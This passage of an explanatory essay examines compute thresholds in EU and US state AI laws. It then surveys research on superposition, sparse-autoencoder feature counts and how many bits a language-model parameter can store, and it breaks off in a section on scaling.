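# Effective capacity beyond parameter counts, and what it means for compute-based AI regulation

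## What parameter counts and compute thresholds measure

A compute threshold is the amount of training arithmetic above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations for its strictest rules on AI models, and laws in California, New York and Illinois set one at 10^26. Lawmakers want these thresholds to identify the most capable models, the ones that could help most with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. But training compute measures only what went into a model, and what the model can do also depends on other things.

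### Parameters, dimensions and tokens

These laws mostly concern language models, which are neural networks that process and generate text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The network represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the network's dimension, or width. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies it by large tables of adjustable numbers and adds up the products to produce a new list of the same length. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a "70B" model has 70 billion of them.

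A language model's parameter count is far larger than its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent a token at a given layer. A table that turns a list of d numbers into another list of d numbers holds d² parameters. A standard layer of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has about twelve tables' worth. Four are for attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and eight process each token on its own. At a width of 8,192, each layer has 12 × 8,192², or about 805 million, parameters, and 80 layers have about 64 billion. A model of roughly the 70B class may therefore represent a token at a given layer with only about eight thousand numbers.

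Training sets the parameters, and it has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of text. At each one the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Post-training covers what the developer does afterwards: fine-tuning on smaller, specialised datasets, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. In the models that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, post-training took far less computation than pretraining. Estimates of "training compute" accordingly tended to cover only the final pretraining run. (The EU and California count more than that.)

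### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. People often confuse this total with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. The difference is like that between the distance a car has driven and its speed.

One way to estimate the total is from the hardware: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of that peak achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 50% of the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the total is about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

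The other method requires no knowledge of the hardware. It starts with a single parameter w in a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token.

- In the forward pass, which yields the prediction, the network multiplies w by one incoming value x and adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 operations.
- The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. It needs to know how the error depends on w, which again costs a multiplication and an addition. It also needs to know how the error depends on x, so that the calculation can continue in the layer below, and that costs the same. Together they make 4 operations.

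Each parameter thus costs about 6 operations per token. For N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

The rule leaves out the part of attention whose cost grows with the length of the text in view. Relative to the rest, that part is about the context length divided by twelve times the width. With a width of 8,192 and a context of 8,192 tokens it adds roughly 8%, which is small next to the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows providers in their estimates. (The Commission restricts the formula to "large" dense models, and its footnote calls a model large if the parameter count well exceeds a twelfth of the context length. Any language model passes that. In the paper the footnote draws on, Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the comparison is with the width, which is a real condition.)

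Two cases show where actual models land. A dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (70×10^9) × (15×10^12) ≈ 6.3×10^24 FLOP

and one with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, needs

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and training the 405-billion-parameter model takes nearly four times that threshold. Both fall below the American threshold of 10^26. Training the larger model would take about eight weeks on 16,000 H100 chips at 50% utilisation.

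Neither result follows from the parameter count alone. The same 70-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 FLOP if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Two small models in the European Commission's annex also show the effect of training data. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3×10^23 FLOP. The smaller model used more compute, and only it exceeds the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

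### Scaling laws

Compute would be a strange thing to regulate if it had no regular connection with how well models work. Scaling laws describe that connection. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, for a model's loss: the size of its errors in predicting text it has not seen. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β the extra loss from having too little data. Both shrink as power laws, so each further gain costs a multiple of the last one. If α were 0.3, for instance, ten times the parameters would halve the parameter term and leave the data term where it was.

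Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed compute budget gets the lowest loss by choosing N and D so that αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With that choice, the loss above E falls as a power law in compute, C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With α and β both at 0.3, the combined exponent is 0.15, so halving the loss above E takes about 100 times as much compute.

This is the theoretical case for a compute threshold, and it holds for developers who split their budgets well between parameters and tokens. If a developer uses ten times too many parameters and a tenth of the right number of tokens, C stays the same. But with the exponents above, the parameter term halves, the data term doubles, and the loss above E is 25% higher than necessary. A well-planned run could reach that loss with less than a quarter of the compute. So even in the textbook formula, models with the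 same C can be quite different. The constants also hold only for a given method and kind of data, and a better algorithm changes them.

Loss is also different from capability, meaning the tasks a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that loss improves fairly smoothly with compute, and that capability also improves with compute, but less smoothly. Its example is arithmetic in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, where performance was near zero in the smaller models and then rose well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, someone who knows only the compute can estimate roughly how good a model's predictions will be, but will find it much harder to predict which tasks it will have learned.

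### The thresholds

The AI Act has two thresholds. The lower one is only an indication of whether a model is "general-purpose", and it is based on a parameter count. A recital in the Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission converted this into 10^23 FLOP, the typical compute for a model of that size, and added a condition about what the model can generate. A sufficiently versatile model still counts as general-purpose below 10^23 FLOP, while a system that only transcribes speech is excluded even at 10^24 FLOP.

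The upper threshold concerns "systemic risk". The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do above 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

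The American state laws rely more heavily on the compute threshold. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general one) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition contains no capability test that could add a model below the threshold or exempt one above it. Developers of frontier models have heavier duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

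An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also used compute to define large developers, but the legislature replaced that with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the resulting definitions. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, has the same two figures, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out. It also requires yearly independent audits of large developers, which the other two states do not, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights this requirement.

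| Law | Training compute above | Main consequences | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text (indication) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Applies since August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption, open to challenge) | In addition: notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
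| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; over $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework | Applies since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue, published safety protocols | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Disclosure of safety practices, incident reports; over $500 million in revenue, also yearly outside audits | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

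The details of the California duties come from the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), and the EU enforcement date comes from the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. From that date, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or ask it to withdraw a model.

The EU's upper threshold was still 10^25 as of October 2026, though it may change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the figure as "currently under review". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but Rijo (2026),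 in *Explaining frontier model*, still gave 10^25 as the EU's threshold on October 12.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a US federal order, set the first compute threshold anywhere. Its reporting requirements applied at 10^26 operations, or at a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the state laws use the same 10^26 threshold.

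Both main thresholds made sense given the models of their day. The 10^25 threshold covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the top models when the EU negotiated the Act. The 10^26 threshold, about five times GPT-4's compute, was meant for future systems, since no known model had reached it when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 by June 2025. A handful of models have since reached 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which also cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

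### Why legislators chose training compute

The most practical reason to use a compute threshold is that developers can estimate training compute before a model exists. They reserve chips and plan a training run well ahead, so they know roughly how much compute it will use. A benchmark score couldn't trigger a duty that early because there would be no model to test. Under the AI Act, the European Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the large pretraining run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP.

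Compute is also a single number. Because C is roughly proportional to N times D, one compute threshold can replace separate limits on model size and data. The European Commission considered it unworkable to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, because such models do so many things. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present. California wrote similar priorities into SB 53. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but the third is harder to judge because many developers don't publish their figures.

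A high compute threshold also spares universities, start-ups and hobbyists without needing an explicit exemption, because large training runs are expensive. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25-operation run at tens of millions of euros. As chips improve, the same number of operations costs less and this protection weakens, so the $500 million revenue test in the state laws becomes more important for sparing smaller developers.

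Training compute is worth counting because it correlates with capability. In the years before laws adopted compute thresholds, the models trained with the most compute were by and large the most capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* bases its case on that correlation, but still recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

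The laws in the table set their thresholds in operations, not parameters. Such thresholds work only to the extent that the number of operations tracks what a model can do. Anything that changes how much capability a developer gets per parameter or per FLOP therefore affects how well these thresholds work, including changes that no legislator had in mind. The relevant quantity is a model's effective capacity, meaning what it can store and compute in practice, rather than its parameter count. The two can differ within a single layer, where a list of 8,192 numbers may have to represent far more than 8,192 different things.

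## Superposition: how a network represents more features than it has dimensions

Predicting the next word of a text depends on many of its properties, such as its language, its topic, and whether a quotation is still open. Researchers call such properties features when a network represents them. If every feature needed its own number in a layer, a layer with a width of 4,096 could represent only 4,096 features. Superposition lets a layer represent more features by having them share numbers, which causes some error when several are active together.

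### Directions that overlap slightly

One can picture the d numbers at a layer as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. On the usual account, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space, and the arrow for a given token is a sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here m is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i (an arrow of length 1), and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. For most features on most tokens, xᵢ is zero. An early sign of this structure was that when words are represented as lists of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce the idea.

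To read feature i, a later part of the network multiplies h and wᵢ entry by entry and adds up the products. Doing the same with two feature directions gives their overlap, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). If all the directions are orthogonal, reading feature i returns exactly xᵢ. Otherwise, the reading also includes interference, which is the error contributed by every other active feature in proportion to its overlap with wᵢ.

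Only d directions can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions. Any further direction is a mixture of those d, and the squares of its overlaps with them add up to 1, so at least one overlap must be at least 1/√d in size. With d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. An extra feature therefore has to interfere with at least one of the others, but the interference can be very small.

There is also room for a huge number of such extra directions. The overlap of two random directions is a sum of d tiny products, about half of them negative, so they mostly cancel and leave an overlap of around 1/√d. Overlaps much larger than this are extremely rare, and the chance of one above ε is at most about 2e^(−dε²/2). Among m random directions there are about m²/2 pairs, so all the overlaps will probably stay below ε as long as m is less than about e^(dε²/4). Because the width d is in the exponent, doubling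 it squares the number of directions that fit under the same maximum overlap.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Among a million random directions at a width of 4,096 (244 per dimension), a typical pair has an overlap of 1/64. The largest overlap among all 500 billion pairs is about √(4 ln m / d) ≈ 0.12, where m is the number of directions and d is the width. A more careful calculation gives 0.11, so even the worst pair is about 83 degrees apart. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a classical bound showing that no set of a million directions in this space can have an average squared overlap noticeably below that of random ones.

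Interference becomes a problem when many features are active together. If k features are active, each at strength 1, the reading of any other feature is a sum of k small random overlaps. Because the overlaps vary in sign, their sum grows only with the square root of k, to about √(k/d).

With k = 100, the noise is about 0.16, against a signal of 1. If the network treated a feature as present when its reading exceeded 0.7, it would miss about three of the 100 active features and wrongly detect about four of the million others, so the representation is usable. With k = 2,000, the noise is 0.70, and no cut-off works. At 0.5, for instance, the network would miss about a quarter of the active features and wrongly detect roughly 240,000 inactive ones.

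Two thousand out of a million is only 0.2%, so the features in that failed case are still sparse by any ordinary standard. What matters is the number of active features relative to the width, and the total number of features matters much less. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this exact for random directions. For any given set of k active features, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

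d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

leaving out the allowance that the full formula makes for other sources of noise. With a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, a width of 4,096 can guarantee k = 26. A billion features would reduce that only to 19, while doubling the width would raise it to 53.

This guarantee covers typical combinations of features. Covering every possible combination requires much more width, because in some combinations the overlaps with a feature all push its reading in the same direction, and the interference then grows with k instead of √k. In the example, with overlaps of up to 0.12, four active features could add up to an error of at most 0.48, but five could exceed 0.5. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that linear reading with this stronger guarantee needs a width of nearly k² log m, up to constants,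 and that k² log m is enough. A width of k log(m/k) is enough if the linear reading is replaced by an optimisation that searches for the sparsest explanation of the whole arrow. A single network layer doesn't run such a search, and the paper shows that adding a bias and a non-linear step to the linear reading barely reduces the width needed.

Random directions are also only an approximation of the directions that training produces. In a trained network, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may point in similar directions, and since they tend to occur together, the overlap can even help. The calculation shows that there is room for a million features, but not that a trained network represents that many.

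### What training does in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested this in networks small enough to inspect completely. The inputs are artificial features. Each is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the features x into fewer dimensions with a table of weights W, whose columns are the feature directions, and then tries to reconstruct them:

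h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the trained network always represented the five most important features orthogonally and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more of them, in directions that were no longer orthogonal. The less important features started sharing dimensions before the more important ones did.

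The smallest case of superposition is two features stored in one dimension. The network can give the first feature direction +1 and the second −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. With a ReLU on each output, a positive h activates only the first feature's output, and a negative h activates only the second's. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out. Shi and colleagues work out the expected errors for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of p, while sharing the dimension gives 2p². For features that are on 1% of the time, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout of h can never recover more than half of either feature's variance.

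Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the two features and found that the trained network switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the second feature the dimension to itself. With more features the sharing took on geometric patterns. To describe them they defined a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it gets:

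Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with no overlaps has Dᵢ = 1. In an opposite pair each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane overlap by −1/2, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, or three features in two dimensions. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at these values and at a few others, such as 3/4 (a tetrahedron, with four features in three dimensions) and 2/5 (a pentagon, with five in two).

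The neat shapes are probably specific to this set-up, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. Other loss functions and correlated features produce different arrangements. The broader finding has held up better. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied the same toy model and found that the number of represented features rises continuously with width until a phase transition, after which the network represents all of them.

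### Dividing up the dimensions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats dimensions as a limited resource to explain why training gives one feature a whole dimension, another a fraction and a third nothing. It calls a feature's fraction of a dimension its capacity, and its formula for capacity is equivalent to the dimensionality above. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their sum can't exceed the number of dimensions.

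If a little more capacity reduced the loss more for feature A than for feature B, the network could improve by shifting capacity from B to A. In the best allocation no such shift helps, so all the features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. Features whose marginal benefit would still be higher than this with a full dimension get a full dimension, and features whose marginal benefit is lower even at zero capacity get none. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increment of capacity reduced the loss more than the last, the best allocation would represent some features fully and leave out the rest.

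Sparsity is what produces the diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues solved a toy model in which the network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. The result depends on the features' kurtosis κ, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher for features that are usually zero. With κ at 3 or below, features get all or nothing. Above 3, there is a price λ at which the capacities exactly use up the dimensions, and

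- a feature with importance vᵢ above λ gets a full dimension,
- a feature with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1) gets nothing,
- a feature in between gets a fraction.

A feature that is active 1% of the time, and normally distributed when active, has a kurtosis of 300. Features then share dimensions when their importance is between about λ/150 and λ, so features of very different importance can share them. With a kurtosis of 4, the range would run only from 2λ/3 to λ.

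### Computing is more expensive than representing

Besides storing features and reading them back, a layer of a language model has to compute new ones, for example "this is about a tennis final in England" from "tennis", "final" and "England". Computing features takes far more resources than storing them.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied a simple version in which the input features are either on or off and the network must compute m′ new features, each the AND of two inputs (on only if both are on). They derived their lower bound with a counting argument.

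1. A layer could deliver the same m′ ANDs in m′! different orders, and each order is a different function.
2. One architecture must be able to compute any of these functions, with only its parameters changing. Different functions need different parameter settings, so almost all of them need a setting at least log₂(m′!) bits long, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′.
3. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters.
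4. A layer connecting n neurons to n others has n² parameters. With a fixed number of such layers, n² must be at least on the order of m′ log m′, so n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).

Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, so the number of features can grow almost quadratically with the number of neurons. Features can't outnumber parameters once log m′ exceeds the number of bits per parameter, which the next section discusses, because each feature requires about log m′ bits of parameters. For example, one table of 4,096 × 4,096 one-bit parameters could specify the ordering of about 900,000 ANDs, or about 220 per neuron and one for every 18 parameters.

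By contrast, storing m features, with a fixed number active, takes a width proportional to log m, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. The bound on computation is the main theoretical reason to doubt that superposition makes a network's size almost irrelevant to how much it can do. It is also a reason to measure size by parameter count rather than width, and it limits how far anyone can compress a model without narrowing the range of functions it can compute.

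The bound is close to the best possible. Adler and Shavit constructed networks that compute any such list of ANDs without error, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters, as long as only a few inputs are active at once. Each output is assigned a random set of neurons as its channel. The network sends both of the output's inputs to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron subtracts 1 from what it receives, so it ends at 1 if both inputs are active and at zero if only one is. The channels of different outputs overlap, so some neurons fire by accident, but the network averages over the whole channel and rounds off the remaining noise. Inputs that feed into very many outputs need separate treatment. The network must also be much larger if more inputs can be active at once, growing by a factor of about v × 2ᵛ × log m for v active inputs.

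The lower bound holds for any network structure and activation function, even if the network errs on a constant fraction of the test inputs, up to just under half. But it applies to architectures that can be set to compute any member of a large family of functions, such as all ordered lists of ANDs or all ways of rearranging the inputs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven minimum with errors drops to the order of m′ bits. There is no such bound for one fixed function. Shi and colleagues give the example of a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024), which makes every pairwise AND of m inputs readable from roughly √m neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. That is about m²/2 features from a layer with about m parameters. These counts somewhat overstate the construction's efficiency, since reading out each AND takes weights of its own and the logarithmic factors can be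 enormous in practice. Still, a very regular function can need far fewer parameters than an arbitrary one.

Nobody has proved a bound of this kind for language models. Adler and Shavit suggest that the counting argument would apply if training the same architecture on differently shuffled copies of a text always produced substantially different functions. They conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. This is correct up to logarithmic factors for the families they studied, but it is only a plausible extrapolation for a trained language model. Whether it holds there depends on how much of the model's behaviour is arbitrary detail (facts, names, idioms) and how much follows compact rules.

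It is also unclear how readily training finds these efficient solutions. Adler and others later found the channel technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way, but Shi and colleagues review a series of less encouraging experiments. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it seemed to do better than computing 50 of them and dropping the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the set-up, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then ran the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which punishes large errors more, the network computed all 100 in superposition, with five to seven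 neurons for each. So a network may have the capacity to compute in superposition and still not use it, depending on the training objective.

### What researchers have counted in real models

Researchers have to find the features in a language model, whereas those in a toy model are known in advance. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on the language model's activations. It converts each list of d numbers into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original as a sum of directions, one for each nonzero entry. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for having many nonzero entries. The directions form a dictionary, and researchers work out what an entry in the longer list stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

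The best-known count dates from 2024, when Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 33.5 million entries on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Adler and Shavit put the number of interpretable features found at about twelve million. One of them, for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. The Anthropic researchers thought it quite likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the model's features.

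These numbers aren't direct counts of a model's features, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it. Anthropic chose 33.5 million entries for its largest. Researchers probably can't find the true number by enlarging the dictionary until it rebuilds the activations perfectly, because the error doesn't seem to approach zero. Shi and colleagues report an extrapolation by Engels and colleagues, fitted to dictionaries for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, in which about 19% of the variation would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Part of that remainder may be structure that doesn't consist of sparse single directions. For example, some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

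A more basic objection is that a larger dictionary may just divide the same features more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The nine entries describe nothing new, but each input now needs one active entry instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

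Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 entries. When they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the smaller dictionary's accuracy, which showed that it had been missing information. Others duplicated what was already there. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions of another dictionary and found that many entries could be broken down into simpler ones. The entry for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Small dictionaries are thus incomplete and large ones contain compounds, and Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective.

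Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case of splitting. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data from exactly two features, and on this data a random dictionary with 1,000 entries scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two. In an example of a related failure, called absorption, an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short" because a more specific entry for "short" encoded that information instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives such effects from the training objective. Dictionary learning reliably recovers two features if switching one off leaves the other free to take any of its values. A general feature and its special cases violate that condition.

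The most recent evidence gives more support to the idea that a network has a definite set of features to count. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if activations are sparse sums of basic features, the decomposition is essentially unique, and larger dictionaries should recover more of the basic features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with some 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. Some general features disappeared as dictionaries grew and came back in still larger ones, which their theory predicts but simple splitting doesn't.

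This makes it harder to dismiss dictionary entries, at least the common ones, as artefacts, but it doesn't establish the total number of features. Seventy per cent of 4,000 is about 2,800, and embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions, so that result alone doesn't show that stable features outnumber dimensions. Peng and colleagues treat the true number of features as unknown and probably very large. Anyone who wanted to regulate models by their number of features would have to specify the dictionary's size, sparsity penalty and training text, and a different specification would give the same model a different number.

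## How much a parameter can store, and what superposition implies about model size

Researchers can't yet count a model's features, but they can measure how much information it has stored. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possible dates carries about 16 bits. A network's storage capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that it can hold.

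### Measuring capacity in bits

Capacity measurements rely on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, a compression program that uses the model needs −log₂ p bits to record that token. For a random sequence, a model that has learned nothing saves no bits and one that has memorised the sequence saves nearly all of them, so the saving measures how much the model has stored. The data must be random because a model can also predict a regular sequence from a rule, just as a person can continue 2, 4, 6 without having memorised it.

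In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. They enlarged the dataset until the amount stored stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. Overall, they estimate that models using 16-bit numbers store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.8. These are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible parameters.

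Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured knowledge that a model can use. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These attributes amount to about 48 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. They turned the facts into short biographies and varied the wording and sentence order each time, so that memorising exact strings would not be enough. They then used each trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

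Models of many widths and depths stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, or roughly one person's facts for every 25 parameters. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. By comparison, the choice between the GPT-2 and LLaMA designs made a 1.3-fold difference at 100 exposures.

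The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes mostly from what each experiment counted. Morris and colleagues counted every bit saved on the random sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts about people, though their models also had to learn English sentences and connect each fact to the right name. Training time differed too. A dataset just big enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model would have been repeated about 57,000 times during training, but Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would add much.

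*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later found a lower figure than either, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for transformers that had to memorise random labels. These networks were tiny, and the smallest stored only about 4,900 bits. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the task and the training, and 3.6 is not a universal constant. The more useful finding here is that capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in all three experiments.

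At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 2 gigabytes, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate still exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store only one bit per 520 tokens, so it can't have memorised more than a small fraction of its training text.

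Once a model has no room left to memorise, anything more it learns has to take the form of general patterns. Morris and colleagues observed this when they trained models on real text. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With larger datasets, they memorised less about each passage and began to predict unfamiliar text better. A model's capacity in bits therefore limits how many arbitrary facts it can hold, but is a poor guide to its skills, because a compact rule, such as how to add, covers endless cases.

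Adler and Shavit's bound on computing in superposition loosens only a little at 3.6 bits per parameter. A table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters could then specify the ordering of about three million ANDs, still only one for every five or six parameters.

### Why wider models make smaller errors

Superposition may also help explain why larger models predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network in which some features are more common than others. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Strong weight decay outweighs the benefit of representing rare features, so the network represents only the common ones. With negative weight decay, which keeps the feature directions from shrinking, the network represents all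 of them.

If a network of width d represents only the d most common features, its loss comes from the features it dropped. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1, the total frequency of the dropped features shrinks as d^(1−a). With a = 1.5, doubling the width therefore removes only 29% of the loss. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

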